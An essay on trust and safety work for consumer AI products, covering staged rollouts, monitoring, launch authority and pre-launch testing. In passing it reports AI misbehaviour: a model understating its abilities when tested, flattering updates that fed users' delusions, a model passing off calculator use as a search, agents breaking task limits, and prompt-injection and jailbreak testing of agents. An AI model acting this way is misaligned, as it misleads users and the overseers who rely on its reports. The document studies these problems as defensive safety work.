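# Trust and Safety in the Staged Rollout of Consumer AI Products

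## What trust and safety means for an AI product

Trust and safety is the work a technology company does to keep the use of its product from harming people. The term also covers the staff who do this work, their rules, and the tools they use to prevent, detect and respond to harm. The harm might come from a seller on an auction site who takes the money and never ships the goods, or from a campaign of threats against one user of a social network. A chatbot might cause harm with a reply that pushes a distressed person further into despair.

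Practitioners have never agreed on one definition of trust and safety. The Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023) lists three, and their differences matter more for AI products than they did for websites. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) defines the field by its teams, whose job, according to its *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, is to keep users from "harmful and unwanted experiences". An industry glossary defines it as managing risks from content and conduct, and includes advocating for users' rights and protecting the company's brand. In *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Cryst, Grossman and colleagues call it "the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real human harm". TSPA's definition is more useful for AI products because it covers harm without an abuser, such as when a chatbot's replies feed a user's delusion. The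 journal's definition excludes such cases because it requires someone to abuse the internet.

### Origins of the field

The phrase "trust and safety" caught on at eBay. Cryst and colleagues recount that the auction site used it in a 1999 press release for SafeHarbor, a programme that gave traders customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the deal goes through. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team that tried to spot fraud before the buyer's money reached the seller. "Trust" meant strangers' confidence in one another and in eBay, and "safety" meant keeping them from harm.

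Before the early 2000s, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, moderation mostly meant a site owner deleting comments or blocking a spammer, often with no published rules and no way to appeal. Once millions of people were posting in public on social networks such as Myspace, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, the companies hired moderators, wrote detailed content policies and built software to find violations.

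Law also shaped trust and safety. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shielded online services from liability for what other people posted and left them free to moderate it. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempted hosts that removed illegal material quickly once they knew of it. Many companies set up trust and safety teams partly to comply with such laws, which is why some teams still sit close to the legal department. Both laws were written for content that came from somebody other than the company, so they fit chatbots badly, because a chatbot's replies are generated by the company's own product.

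AI companies drew on trust and safety early. Trust and safety executives Jeff Dunn and Alice Hunsberger wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Navigating Trust and Safety in the World of Generative AI* that OpenAI hired experts from the field for red teaming before it released ChatGPT. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a product behave harmfully, as a malicious user would. By August 2025 Anthropic had joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an older industry body whose members share digital fingerprints of terrorist material. That summer, ISO/IEC published the field's first international standard, *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025), drafted by an industry consortium called the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership.

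### The model and the product

A consumer AI product is an AI system that a company offers to the general public, such as a chatbot, an image generator or a companion app. It is built around a model, the trained program that turns a user's request into a reply. The company adds an interface, user accounts, filters, sometimes a memory of earlier conversations, and usually a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions alongside the user's input. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes the same distinction, stating that a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

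Public debate about AI safety tends to blur the safety of models with the safety of products. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) argues that the debate concentrates on general-purpose models and neglects the products people use every day. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety. Downstream safety is the traditional concern of safety engineers, who assess a system in its context of use; for a self-driving car, that means the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Upstream safety concerns properties of a model that hold across applications, such as whether it can evade human control or will produce instructions for a bomb.

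Trust and safety is mostly work on the product rather than the model, because the same model can carry very different risks in different products. Potapov gives two examples in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, a piece for an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation. Adding voice cloning to a text generator immediately makes it possible to impersonate someone's relative. A companion that remembers its user for months and builds a rapport can be exploited in ways that a chatbot with no memory cannot. Neither change requires a new language model, so a safety test of the model alone would miss both risks.

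### What changes when the company's own model writes the content

A social network carries messages between people, while a chatbot is itself a party to the conversation. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two feature by feature and finds much in common: both record what users do, adapt to them, and have to moderate. But social platforms generally moderate after a post has gone up, often visibly. AI companies mostly do it before the user sees anything, by training the model to refuse or by filtering its output. This gives the company more control, since it can prevent a harmful image from being created, but also more responsibility for what gets through. Potapov describes the platform as having become part of the production process.

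Safety rules can reduce users' trust in an AI product. Users usually know when their post has been removed, but they may never learn that a rule caused a bland or evasive answer, which leaves them little to appeal. Farzaneh Badiei of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership argued in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, an interview with Tews (2026), that a company that pursues safety and ignores trust ends up removing content arbitrarily and losing its users' confidence. A company whose AI product refuses requests without explanation runs the same risk.

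Conversations with an AI product are also private. Social platforms rely heavily on users to report abuse, and even a private message has a recipient who can complain. A chatbot conversation normally involves only one person, who will not report themselves if they are planning harm and may not recognize the harm if the conversation is hurting them. Victims elsewhere are little help, because the damage often happens on another service. Someone who receives an extortion message may report it to the messaging app without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. The AI company therefore depends far more than a social platform does on its own detection, especially on classifiers, which are models that label a message, image or account as likely or unlikely to break a rule.

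Those labels are hard to get right, because the same request can be harmless or dangerous. The standard example comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link, can look exactly like an ordinary note about an urgent deadline. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model. One such defence is to review whole accounts, because an analyst who can see hundreds of requests from one user has much more evidence than a model judging a single message.

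A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of these points but objects to the blanket conclusion, arguing that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. The disagreement is narrower than it looks from the titles, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which models should refuse to produce because it is harmful however it is used. Training a model to refuse can work when the request itself contains enough information to judge it. Otherwise, somebody has to look at the account, the pattern of use, or the place where the harm occurs.

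An AI product can also harm a user who has no bad intentions. A trust and safety team with a background in social media will look first for violations of the usage policy, the company's rules on what people may and may not use the product for. But a lonely user who talks to a chatbot all night about a false belief, and gets agreement every time, hasn't broken any of those rules. The problem is in the product's replies. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "harm from benign use" and distinguishes it from direct misuse of AI systems. The remedy for this kind of harm is to change the product rather than suspend the user's account.

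A last difference from social networks is that an update to a chatbot changes the content itself. A company usually serves one model, with one set of standing instructions, to a very large number of people, so a single update can change the replies they all receive on the same day. A social network can do something similar by changing how it ranks posts, but that only changes which human posts people see. A bad behavior introduced in a chatbot's training reaches cautious and vulnerable users alike before anyone has had time to notice it. A fix reaches them just as fast once someone has spotted the problem.

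### Neighbouring safety teams

Several other groups in an AI company also work on "safety", and outsiders easily confuse them with trust and safety. The boundaries vary between companies, but each group's typical problems are different enough to tell apart. For example, a user asking a chatbot for personalised messages to blackmail teenagers is clearly a trust and safety problem. The company needs a rule against it, a way to detect it and someone to act on the account.

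Model alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend. A typical alignment problem is a model that can tell when it is being tested and understates its harmful abilities. A usage policy would not help, because no user has done anything wrong. Researchers have to find out why training produced the behaviour. In practice, alignment overlaps with trust and safety. Kelley and colleagues observe that many trust and safety jobs resemble those in "responsible AI", a broad label for building fair, reliable and ethical systems.

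Information security protects computer systems from people who break into them. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos (formerly Facebook's chief security officer), Grossman and Pfefferkorn, uses two examples to distinguish it from trust and safety. It is a security problem when a hacker breaks a technical control to get private data out of a social network's database. When somebody sends a cruel message through the network, the system works as designed but a person is still harmed, which makes it a trust and safety problem. For AI products, the equivalent security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in, say, a web page to hijack an AI agent that reads it.

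Tests for catastrophic capabilities check whether a model would give real help to someone attempting mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon. The usual method is an uplift study, which measures how much more a would-be attacker can do with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists these assessments separately from the Safeguards team's tests on self-harm and child exploitation. One success with a pathogen could be a disaster, whereas many consumer harms become serious because they occur at a small rate across an enormous number of conversations.

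Legal compliance concerns what the law obliges a company to do. For example, statute sets out a company's duties when it receives a copyright takedown notice. Trust and safety teams often process these notices in bulk, though, as Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan point out in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*. Stamos and colleagues hold that the vast majority of a platform's decisions require standards well beyond its legal duties.

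People in the field have tried to define these boundaries formally. Badiei and colleagues removed "data protection" from their industry glossary because the privacy profession already had its own definitions, and dropped "denial of service", an attack that takes a website offline, because it belonged to information security. The ISO/IEC standard likewise leaves security and privacy to other standards. Clear boundaries help a company assign work, but they can also leave some problems that no team is responsible for.

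Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its user and affirm what they already believe, is the clearest case. It starts in training, so it looks like an alignment problem, but the harm may appear only after weeks of conversation with a particular kind of user, where a trust and safety team would see it. It involves no intruder for a security team to stop and no weapon, and it may be unclear whether any law applies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, treats it under mental health and consumer protection, apart from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The work it recommends there is spread across six sections of the agenda and includes specifying how a model should behave, screening it before release, testing its effects on mental health in trials, monitoring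 for vulnerable users and providing clear routes for raising concerns. A company could assign each item to a different team and complete them all, yet still have nobody responsible for the user.

### From design to daily operation

Trust and safety work begins while a product or feature is being designed, when staff ask how people could misuse it and whom it could hurt even without misuse. They write or amend the usage policy, along with a more detailed internal version for the people who will enforce it. Red teamers then attack the product, and their findings go to the engineers who train the model, write its system prompt or build its filters. If the company decides to launch, it may choose a staged rollout, which starts with limited users or features and expands when the product meets stated conditions. Once people are using the product, classifiers check conversations, and human reviewers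 examine some of what the classifiers flag and escalate difficult cases to colleagues with more expertise or authority. The company may respond by steering a reply, warning a user, closing an account or switching a feature off. It may also have to explain itself to users, researchers and regulators. Staff use the cases they missed to update the rules and tests, and they have to keep doing so because both the product and the people trying to misuse it keep changing.

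## The argument that a staged rollout needs a trust and safety function

Releasing a product to a few people first is cautious only if the company does something with what it learns from them. The case for having a trust and safety function in place before that first stage rests on four premises:

1. Some harms appear only when real people use the product.
2. Limiting the number of users reduces harm only if somebody detects the problem and can change the product before more people get it.
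3. Detecting harm, judging it and acting on it take rules, tools and trained people, and the company needs these before the first stage begins.
4. People whose success depends on growth will not do this work reliably unless somebody else has authority over the launch.

If all four are true, a company that stages a release without anyone doing trust and safety work has mostly released the product more slowly. The function would then be necessary for a responsible rollout but not sufficient, since a well-staffed company can still miss a problem, or see it and launch anyway.

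### Harms that appear only in use

When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers in 2020, it built its rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists other misuse that turned up, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies. Other failures are hard to see even when someone reads the model's reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent when the user ran the code and complained that the data was gone.

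OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* concludes from this experience that developers cannot predict every problem from theory, so they have to test their systems in the real world. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this principle because it makes its money by releasing products, but the examples are real.

Better testing could find more of these harms before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted how often the replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about the use of a tool. For banned content whose true rate later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.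 Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The method would also have caught "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and passed it off as a search, before GPT-5.1 came out.

Calculator hacking was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as the simulation had forecast. Overall, the forecasts of exact rates for that model were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, and that old conversations may be a poor guide after a major change to the product. The developer of a new product has no old conversations but can use public ones, which gave OpenAI less accurate but still useful forecasts.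 However, archived text chats are little help in predicting how a teenager will get on with a talking companion that remembers earlier conversations.

The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it cannot show what the user would do next. Developers can have a second AI model play the user, but these simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing customers of the same customer service agent. The simulators gave complete information up front and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a similar comparison with people in four countries, found that simulated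 users exposed different failures from those real users encountered.

Chatbots can perform much worse with users than they do alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Three chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, partly because the users left out symptoms. The models date from 2024, and a newer one may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but someone has to test it with people to find out.

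Bean and colleagues recommend doing such tests before a public launch. This is a fair correction to the premise, because a good trial with recruited participants would reveal some of the harm that seems to appear only in use. It would still miss harm that is rare or slow to develop, and harm involving people no company would knowingly recruit, such as someone developing a delusion.

### A limited release that nobody watches

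Software engineers call a small trial release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change "and its evaluation", so the definition includes monitoring the release. With that evaluation, canary releases work well for ordinary software. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

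Suppose a company with 10 million users releases a harmful new feature to 1% of them without evaluating its effects, then releases it to everyone after 14 days. The first stage adds up to 1.4 million user-days of exposure (one user-day is one user exposed for one day), and each day after the full release adds another 10 million. The first stage delays the harm to the other 99% of users by two weeks but does not prevent it.

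A company that releases the same feature to all 10 million users at once, but has excellent monitoring and withdraws it after two days, accumulates 20 million user-days of exposure. The unwatched release passes that total on its second day at full size, so good monitoring can reduce exposure more than a small first stage does. A company that does both stops at 1.4 million user-days, even if it needs the whole 14 days to spot the problem among its 1%. The difference matters most for harm that nobody can undo. If a chatbot encourages a suicide on the first day, a rollback on the second only protects other people.

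People outside the company usually notice when a product causes problems. Users complained so loudly about the flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. A company might reasonably ask why it should pay a trust and safety team to find problems that outsiders report for free.

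A company receives user complaints even without a trust and safety function, but they come late and miss some problems. Users complain about what annoys them, so someone whose grand theory a chatbot has just praised is unlikely to complain. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the emails alerted the company, but its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so OpenAI could not see how widespread the problem was.

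Outsiders can't fill that gap because, as OpenAI itself points out, they generally have no access to private conversations. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies let outside researchers see internal data but could withdraw the access at any time. Complaints and press reports are useful, but someone inside the company has to read them, check them against the conversations and change the product.

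### Who could do the work

Detecting misuse depends on someone deciding what to look for. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had taken longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It also ended the waiting list for its developer service only after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a later arrangement for users who seem to be planning to hurt someone. Their conversations go to a small team that knows the usage policies and has the authority to ban accounts.

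The need for specialist staff requires a separate argument, because the engineers who built the product know it best and can fix it fastest. But *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, an O'Reilly chapter on Google's methods, warns that good engineers may not know the pitfalls of launching to millions of people, which is why Google set up a dedicated team. The chapter is about keeping services running, and recognising grooming or a manic episode is even further from an engineer's training.

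Automation is a more serious alternative. Sheahan had AI judges pick out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour, and the more capable judges agreed more closely with human experts about how serious each problem was. The judges can cover millions of conversations, which people cannot. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who could not keep up. OpenAI has also used GPT-4 to help develop its content policy and to make moderation decisions.

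One of Sheahan's examples shows how narrow an automated search can be. ChatGPT had polished a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The automated judge flagged the conversation because the user sounded upset, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". It would probably have missed a calm scammer. Somebody has to notice gaps like this and decide what else to search for.

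Companies can also hire contractors to do skilled testing. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. But a contractor who finds a problem can normally only report it.

A company needs the trust and safety function, but it doesn't need a separate department for it. Engineers, software and contractors can do most of the work as long as somebody is responsible for the rules, handles the hard cases and is accountable for the result. An organisation chart doesn't show whether anyone does this. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It would be more useful to know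 who runs the assessments now and whether a bad result can still stop a launch.

### Authority over the launch

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues against trusting companies to restrain themselves, because they can quietly drop voluntary commitments that get in the way of growth. It says that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Even a well-intentioned manager with that target has a reason to doubt any warning that would slow the product down.

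The same choices sometimes serve both growth and safety. OpenAI found in 2022 that developers overwhelmingly preferred the models it had trained to follow users' intentions, which were also less likely to produce harmful answers. Potapov argues that app stores and investors punish companies for safety lapses. Managers pursuing growth will therefore often do the right thing. Flattery from a model is a harder case because users like it and come back for more.

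A skilled monitoring team that can see every conversation but has no power to stop anything protects users only if the product manager agrees with its warnings. If the team reports a problem on the first day and the product manager disagrees, users are no safer than they would be without monitoring, and the company can no longer claim it didn't know. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

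Something close to this happened at OpenAI after a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. Safety researchers suggested nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of the same article, the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea "fell by the wayside" until months later, after reports of severe harm. The colleagues may have been right about the study, but a break reminder is a modest precaution, and it seems that nobody had the job of deciding how much evidence it needed.

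A separate team can be ignored too. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* calls a launch coordinator a "nonpartisan advisor" who mediates between engineers, product managers and marketing, but they can reject an adviser's advice. Separation helps only if someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on growth can delay the launch, and anyone who overrules that person should have to do so openly. A determined chief executive could still push the launch through. The law could give managers with growth targets a reason to listen to the team. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would oblige chatbot companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors.

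### The case against heavy safeguards

Extra testing delays people's access to a product that might help them. OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use. It now cites that decision as an example of caution out of proportion to a system's power, in a passage thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company prefers to release systems step by step, learn from them and "put the benefits of AI into people's hands".

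Some precautions burden honest users and do little to prevent misuse. OpenAI once limited the length of the texts its models could write because it feared long propaganda articles, but a pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking. Wrongly refusing a request does the same kind of harm on a smaller scale, as when a nurse asks about overdoses and gets only a helpline number. Even a change that works can take away something users value. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less validating in August 2025, some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend.

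Monitoring also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The purpose was to improve OpenAI's models rather than to protect anyone, but the loss of privacy is much the same. Williams and colleagues reduced this loss in their simulations by automatically removing identifying details and excluding users who had not allowed such use of their data. Those measures work for counting failures but don't help a reviewer who has to find a particular user in danger. There is also a trade-off, because a company that refuses fewer requests in advance has to monitor more closely afterwards.

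The charge of paternalism came up at OpenAI in 2020 over Replika, an app that used the company's model to create AI friends. Krueger tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She thought it was risky to let Replika use it, but some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Cutting people off was also risky, since some users said they needed their companions to cope with depression. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. By October 2025, Altman considered the serious mental health problems mitigated, and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

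The argument from liberty is strong when an informed adult risks only their own wellbeing. It is much weaker for children, targets of scams, and users whose judgement the chatbot is distorting. The drawbacks of safeguards are good reasons to choose lighter ones in many cases, but somebody still has to make that choice and notice when a restriction does more harm than good. Lighter safeguards cannot fully avoid the loss of privacy, because no company can detect harm in conversations without at least having software read them.

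### What a five-person company would need

Very small companies can do most of this without a formal process. The O'Reilly chapter notes that a company launching one product every three years doesn't need a detailed launch procedure. Potapov's minimum for a generative AI product already on the market includes published child safety standards, a check of each new feature for possible misuse, red teaming, tools to block known abuse images, and a written procedure for extreme material. Potapov recruits members for the Tech Coalition, and the list reflects that alliance's focus on child sexual exploitation. The maker of a companion app would also have to address self-harm and emotional dependence.

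A small company can get many of its trust and safety tools from other organisations. The Tech Coalition offers free guidance to companies that aren't ready to join. Even OpenAI relies on outside help to find child sexual abuse material, including a classifier from Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

Judgement and authority are harder to borrow. One of the five would have to be responsible for the usage policy, read the complaints and flagged conversations, and be able to switch the feature off at night without calling a meeting. The first stage should be small enough for that person to keep up with the reading. If the classifier flags one conversation in 200 and they can read 50 flagged conversations a day, the first stage can have up to 10,000 conversations a day.

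Everyone in a company of five depends on its growth, so none of them is independent. Before the launch, the founders could write down what would make them stop the rollout and give the list to an investor or outside adviser who will ask about it later. This is weaker than independence, but probably enough for a recipe generator. A company building a companion for lonely teenagers isn't ready for even a small first stage if it cannot spare one person to monitor it.

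## Work before launch: rules, tests and the decision to release

Before a launch, a trust and safety team tries to name each harm it can foresee, write a rule against it, test whether the product's replies comply, fix what it can, and decide in advance which results would stop the release. Work on a harm can stop after any of these steps. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery but no test for it when it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

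### Naming harms and writing rules

Anthropic's Safeguards team, which writes the usage policy for the chatbot Claude, sorts possible harms under five headings: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. The team uses the headings to structure a discussion of how likely a misuse is and how large it could become, not to grade products. Headings like these are useful mostly because they help people think past the obvious case. Reviewers of an image generator will think of violent and sexual pictures unprompted, but they might need the economic heading to think of forged receipts, and the societal heading to think of a fake photograph of a burning polling station.

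The rules can be short. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists six areas that Google's rules for its Gemini models cover: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The longer internal version of the rules has to cover cases that a ban on promoting suicide doesn't settle, such as a novelist asking for help with a suicidal character.

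The right answer can also depend on who is asking. Felipe, a technical lead on the Gemini safety team, said on Google's podcast The Prodcast that a hospital may need detailed answers about medical procedures that an ordinary or underage user should perhaps not see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter rules for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18. The model should not engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

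Anthropic tests both its policies and its model in an exercise it calls policy vulnerability testing. Outside experts on subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health first identify their concerns. Testers then give Claude difficult prompts on those subjects and compare its replies with the policy. A bad reply may mean that the model needs more training or that the policy has a gap.

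Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, looked for cases in which Claude might give voters outdated information. Asking when to register to vote breaks no rules, but a model's answer could be outdated if the deadline changed after its training ended. Anthropic added a banner that pointed people asking about the election to sources such as TurboVote.

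### Turning a rule into a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes current practice in unusual detail. The simplest tests use single requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. One set of requests is harmful, and the other is harmless but on the same sensitive subjects. The harmless set is necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful set. Without any product instructions, the model gave a harmless reply to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones.

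Longer conversations take more work to test. Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the user's aims and tactics, and a second Claude model plays that user. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. For covert influence campaigns, the experts wrote 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. The simulated users reveal their purpose gradually, often through ordinary-looking tasks such as editing copy or debugging code, and a reply fails if it gives even part of the help they want.

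Anthropic ran these tests on the model alone and with the standing instructions it receives on claude.ai, the consumer website. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately 60% of the time on its own and 94% of the time with the website's instructions. A companion app built on the same model without comparable instructions could score much closer to 60%.

All these scores depend on how strictly the grader reads the rule. In one test the model declined to name a dose for an injected drug, then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading can count such a reply as a failure because of its procedural detail, even when it discourages drug use. Many people who work in addiction services would call the same reply a good answer. Which view is right is a policy judgement, so the people who wrote the rule should also check the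 grading.

Written tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Red teaming is meant to find others, and Google DeepMind gives the job to specialists outside the team that develops the model. It also uses automated red teaming, in which software tries large numbers of inputs. Parker, a product manager on Gemini safety, told The Prodcast that some of these inputs are attacks and others imitate people using the product in good faith. The good-faith inputs are important for harms such as emotional dependence, where the user isn't trying to break anything.

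A successful attack can then become a permanent test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes checking GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing. However, developers who know the test questions can train the model to pass them without making it safer in general. As a safeguard, Google's guidance for developers describes having a group outside model development run separate "assurance" evaluations. This group keeps strict control of the test data and passes only high-level findings back to the model's developers.

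### Fixing what the tests find

Finding a problem before launch leaves time to fix it properly. Felipe described how long different fixes take at Google. Engineers can block the exact wording of a harmful request almost at once, but users can get around the block by rephrasing. A newer, narrowly targeted kind of training takes a couple of hours, and a couple more to deploy. Even a small extra round of ordinary training takes weeks, mostly because someone has to design it and prepare the data. A company that discovers a problem after launch will therefore rely on weaker fixes for the first hours or days.

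Trust and safety staff also influence training before any test has failed. Anthropic's Safeguards team discusses with the training teams how Claude should behave. It worked with ThroughLine, a company that specializes in online crisis support, on how Claude should respond to people who talk about self-harm. The aim was to keep Claude from refusing such conversations altogether or misreading what the person wanted.

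Some risks require new safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's computer use feature lets Claude operate a computer, and tests before launch showed that it could help people produce and distribute spam. Spam, like phishing, is hard to recognize from a single message. Anthropic built new detection methods, added the option to disable the feature for accounts that showed signs of misuse, and added protections for users against prompt injection. Anthropic hasn't said how much spam these measures stopped, so the case is better evidence that testing changed the product than that the safeguards worked.

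OpenAI went through a similar process in September 2026 with "dots", agents that run continuously and handle a user's email, shopping and other tasks. Human testers posed as colleagues or online services and tried to trick the agents into revealing private information. Their attempts to send data to outside addresses failed, but they found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask its user before acting, then repeated some of the tests, including ones in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. The changes worked in those scenarios.

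OpenAI launched dots with some known vulnerabilities remaining. It argued that attacks typically took a lot of preparation, needed either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. This seems reasonable for a product with few users, but less so as the number grows, because attackers then have more careless users to choose from and more to gain from preparing an attack.

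The classifiers, the form for reporting a bad reply and the switch that turns the feature off must also be ready by launch day. Staff should test each one beforehand, for example by submitting a fake report and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.

### Which results can stop a launch

A blocking evaluation is a test that stops the launch if the product fails it. Companies also run many tests only to record the results. The same test can move from one group to the other, because the only difference is what the company has agreed to do about a bad score. In one test of dots, OpenAI gave the agent a series of related tasks and checked whether it kept to the limits of each. When OpenAI doubled the number of tasks in the middle of the series from five to ten, the share of runs with a violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the violations was severe, and OpenAI published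 the result and went ahead with the launch.

Before launch, a company has to decide which test results are good enough. For child safety, Google DeepMind used "launch thresholds" set by expert teams, and Gemini 3 Pro met them. For its other content rules, it mainly compared the model with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did 3.1 percentage points worse on an automated safety test with images. Staff then read the flagged replies and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers an image generator, says the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews a model's performance before launch.

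Comparing a product with its predecessor is practical because nobody has to decide in the abstract how much harm is acceptable. But it leaves the predecessor's faults in place. A new model that flatters users only slightly less than a very flattering old one will pass. Several declines in a row, each too small to worry anyone, can also add up to a large one.

Test scores can be hard to judge against a fixed pass mark. Test sets usually concentrate on hard cases, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that one reply in ten is harmful in ordinary use. Small tests are also imprecise. Anthropic's figure of 94% for long conversations about self-harm has a margin of error of seven points, so if the pass mark were 90%, the team couldn't tell whether the product had passed. Cutting the margin to two points would take about twelve times as many conversations. The team should decide before the test whether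 the score itself or the bottom of its margin of error must clear the mark, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the convenient answer.

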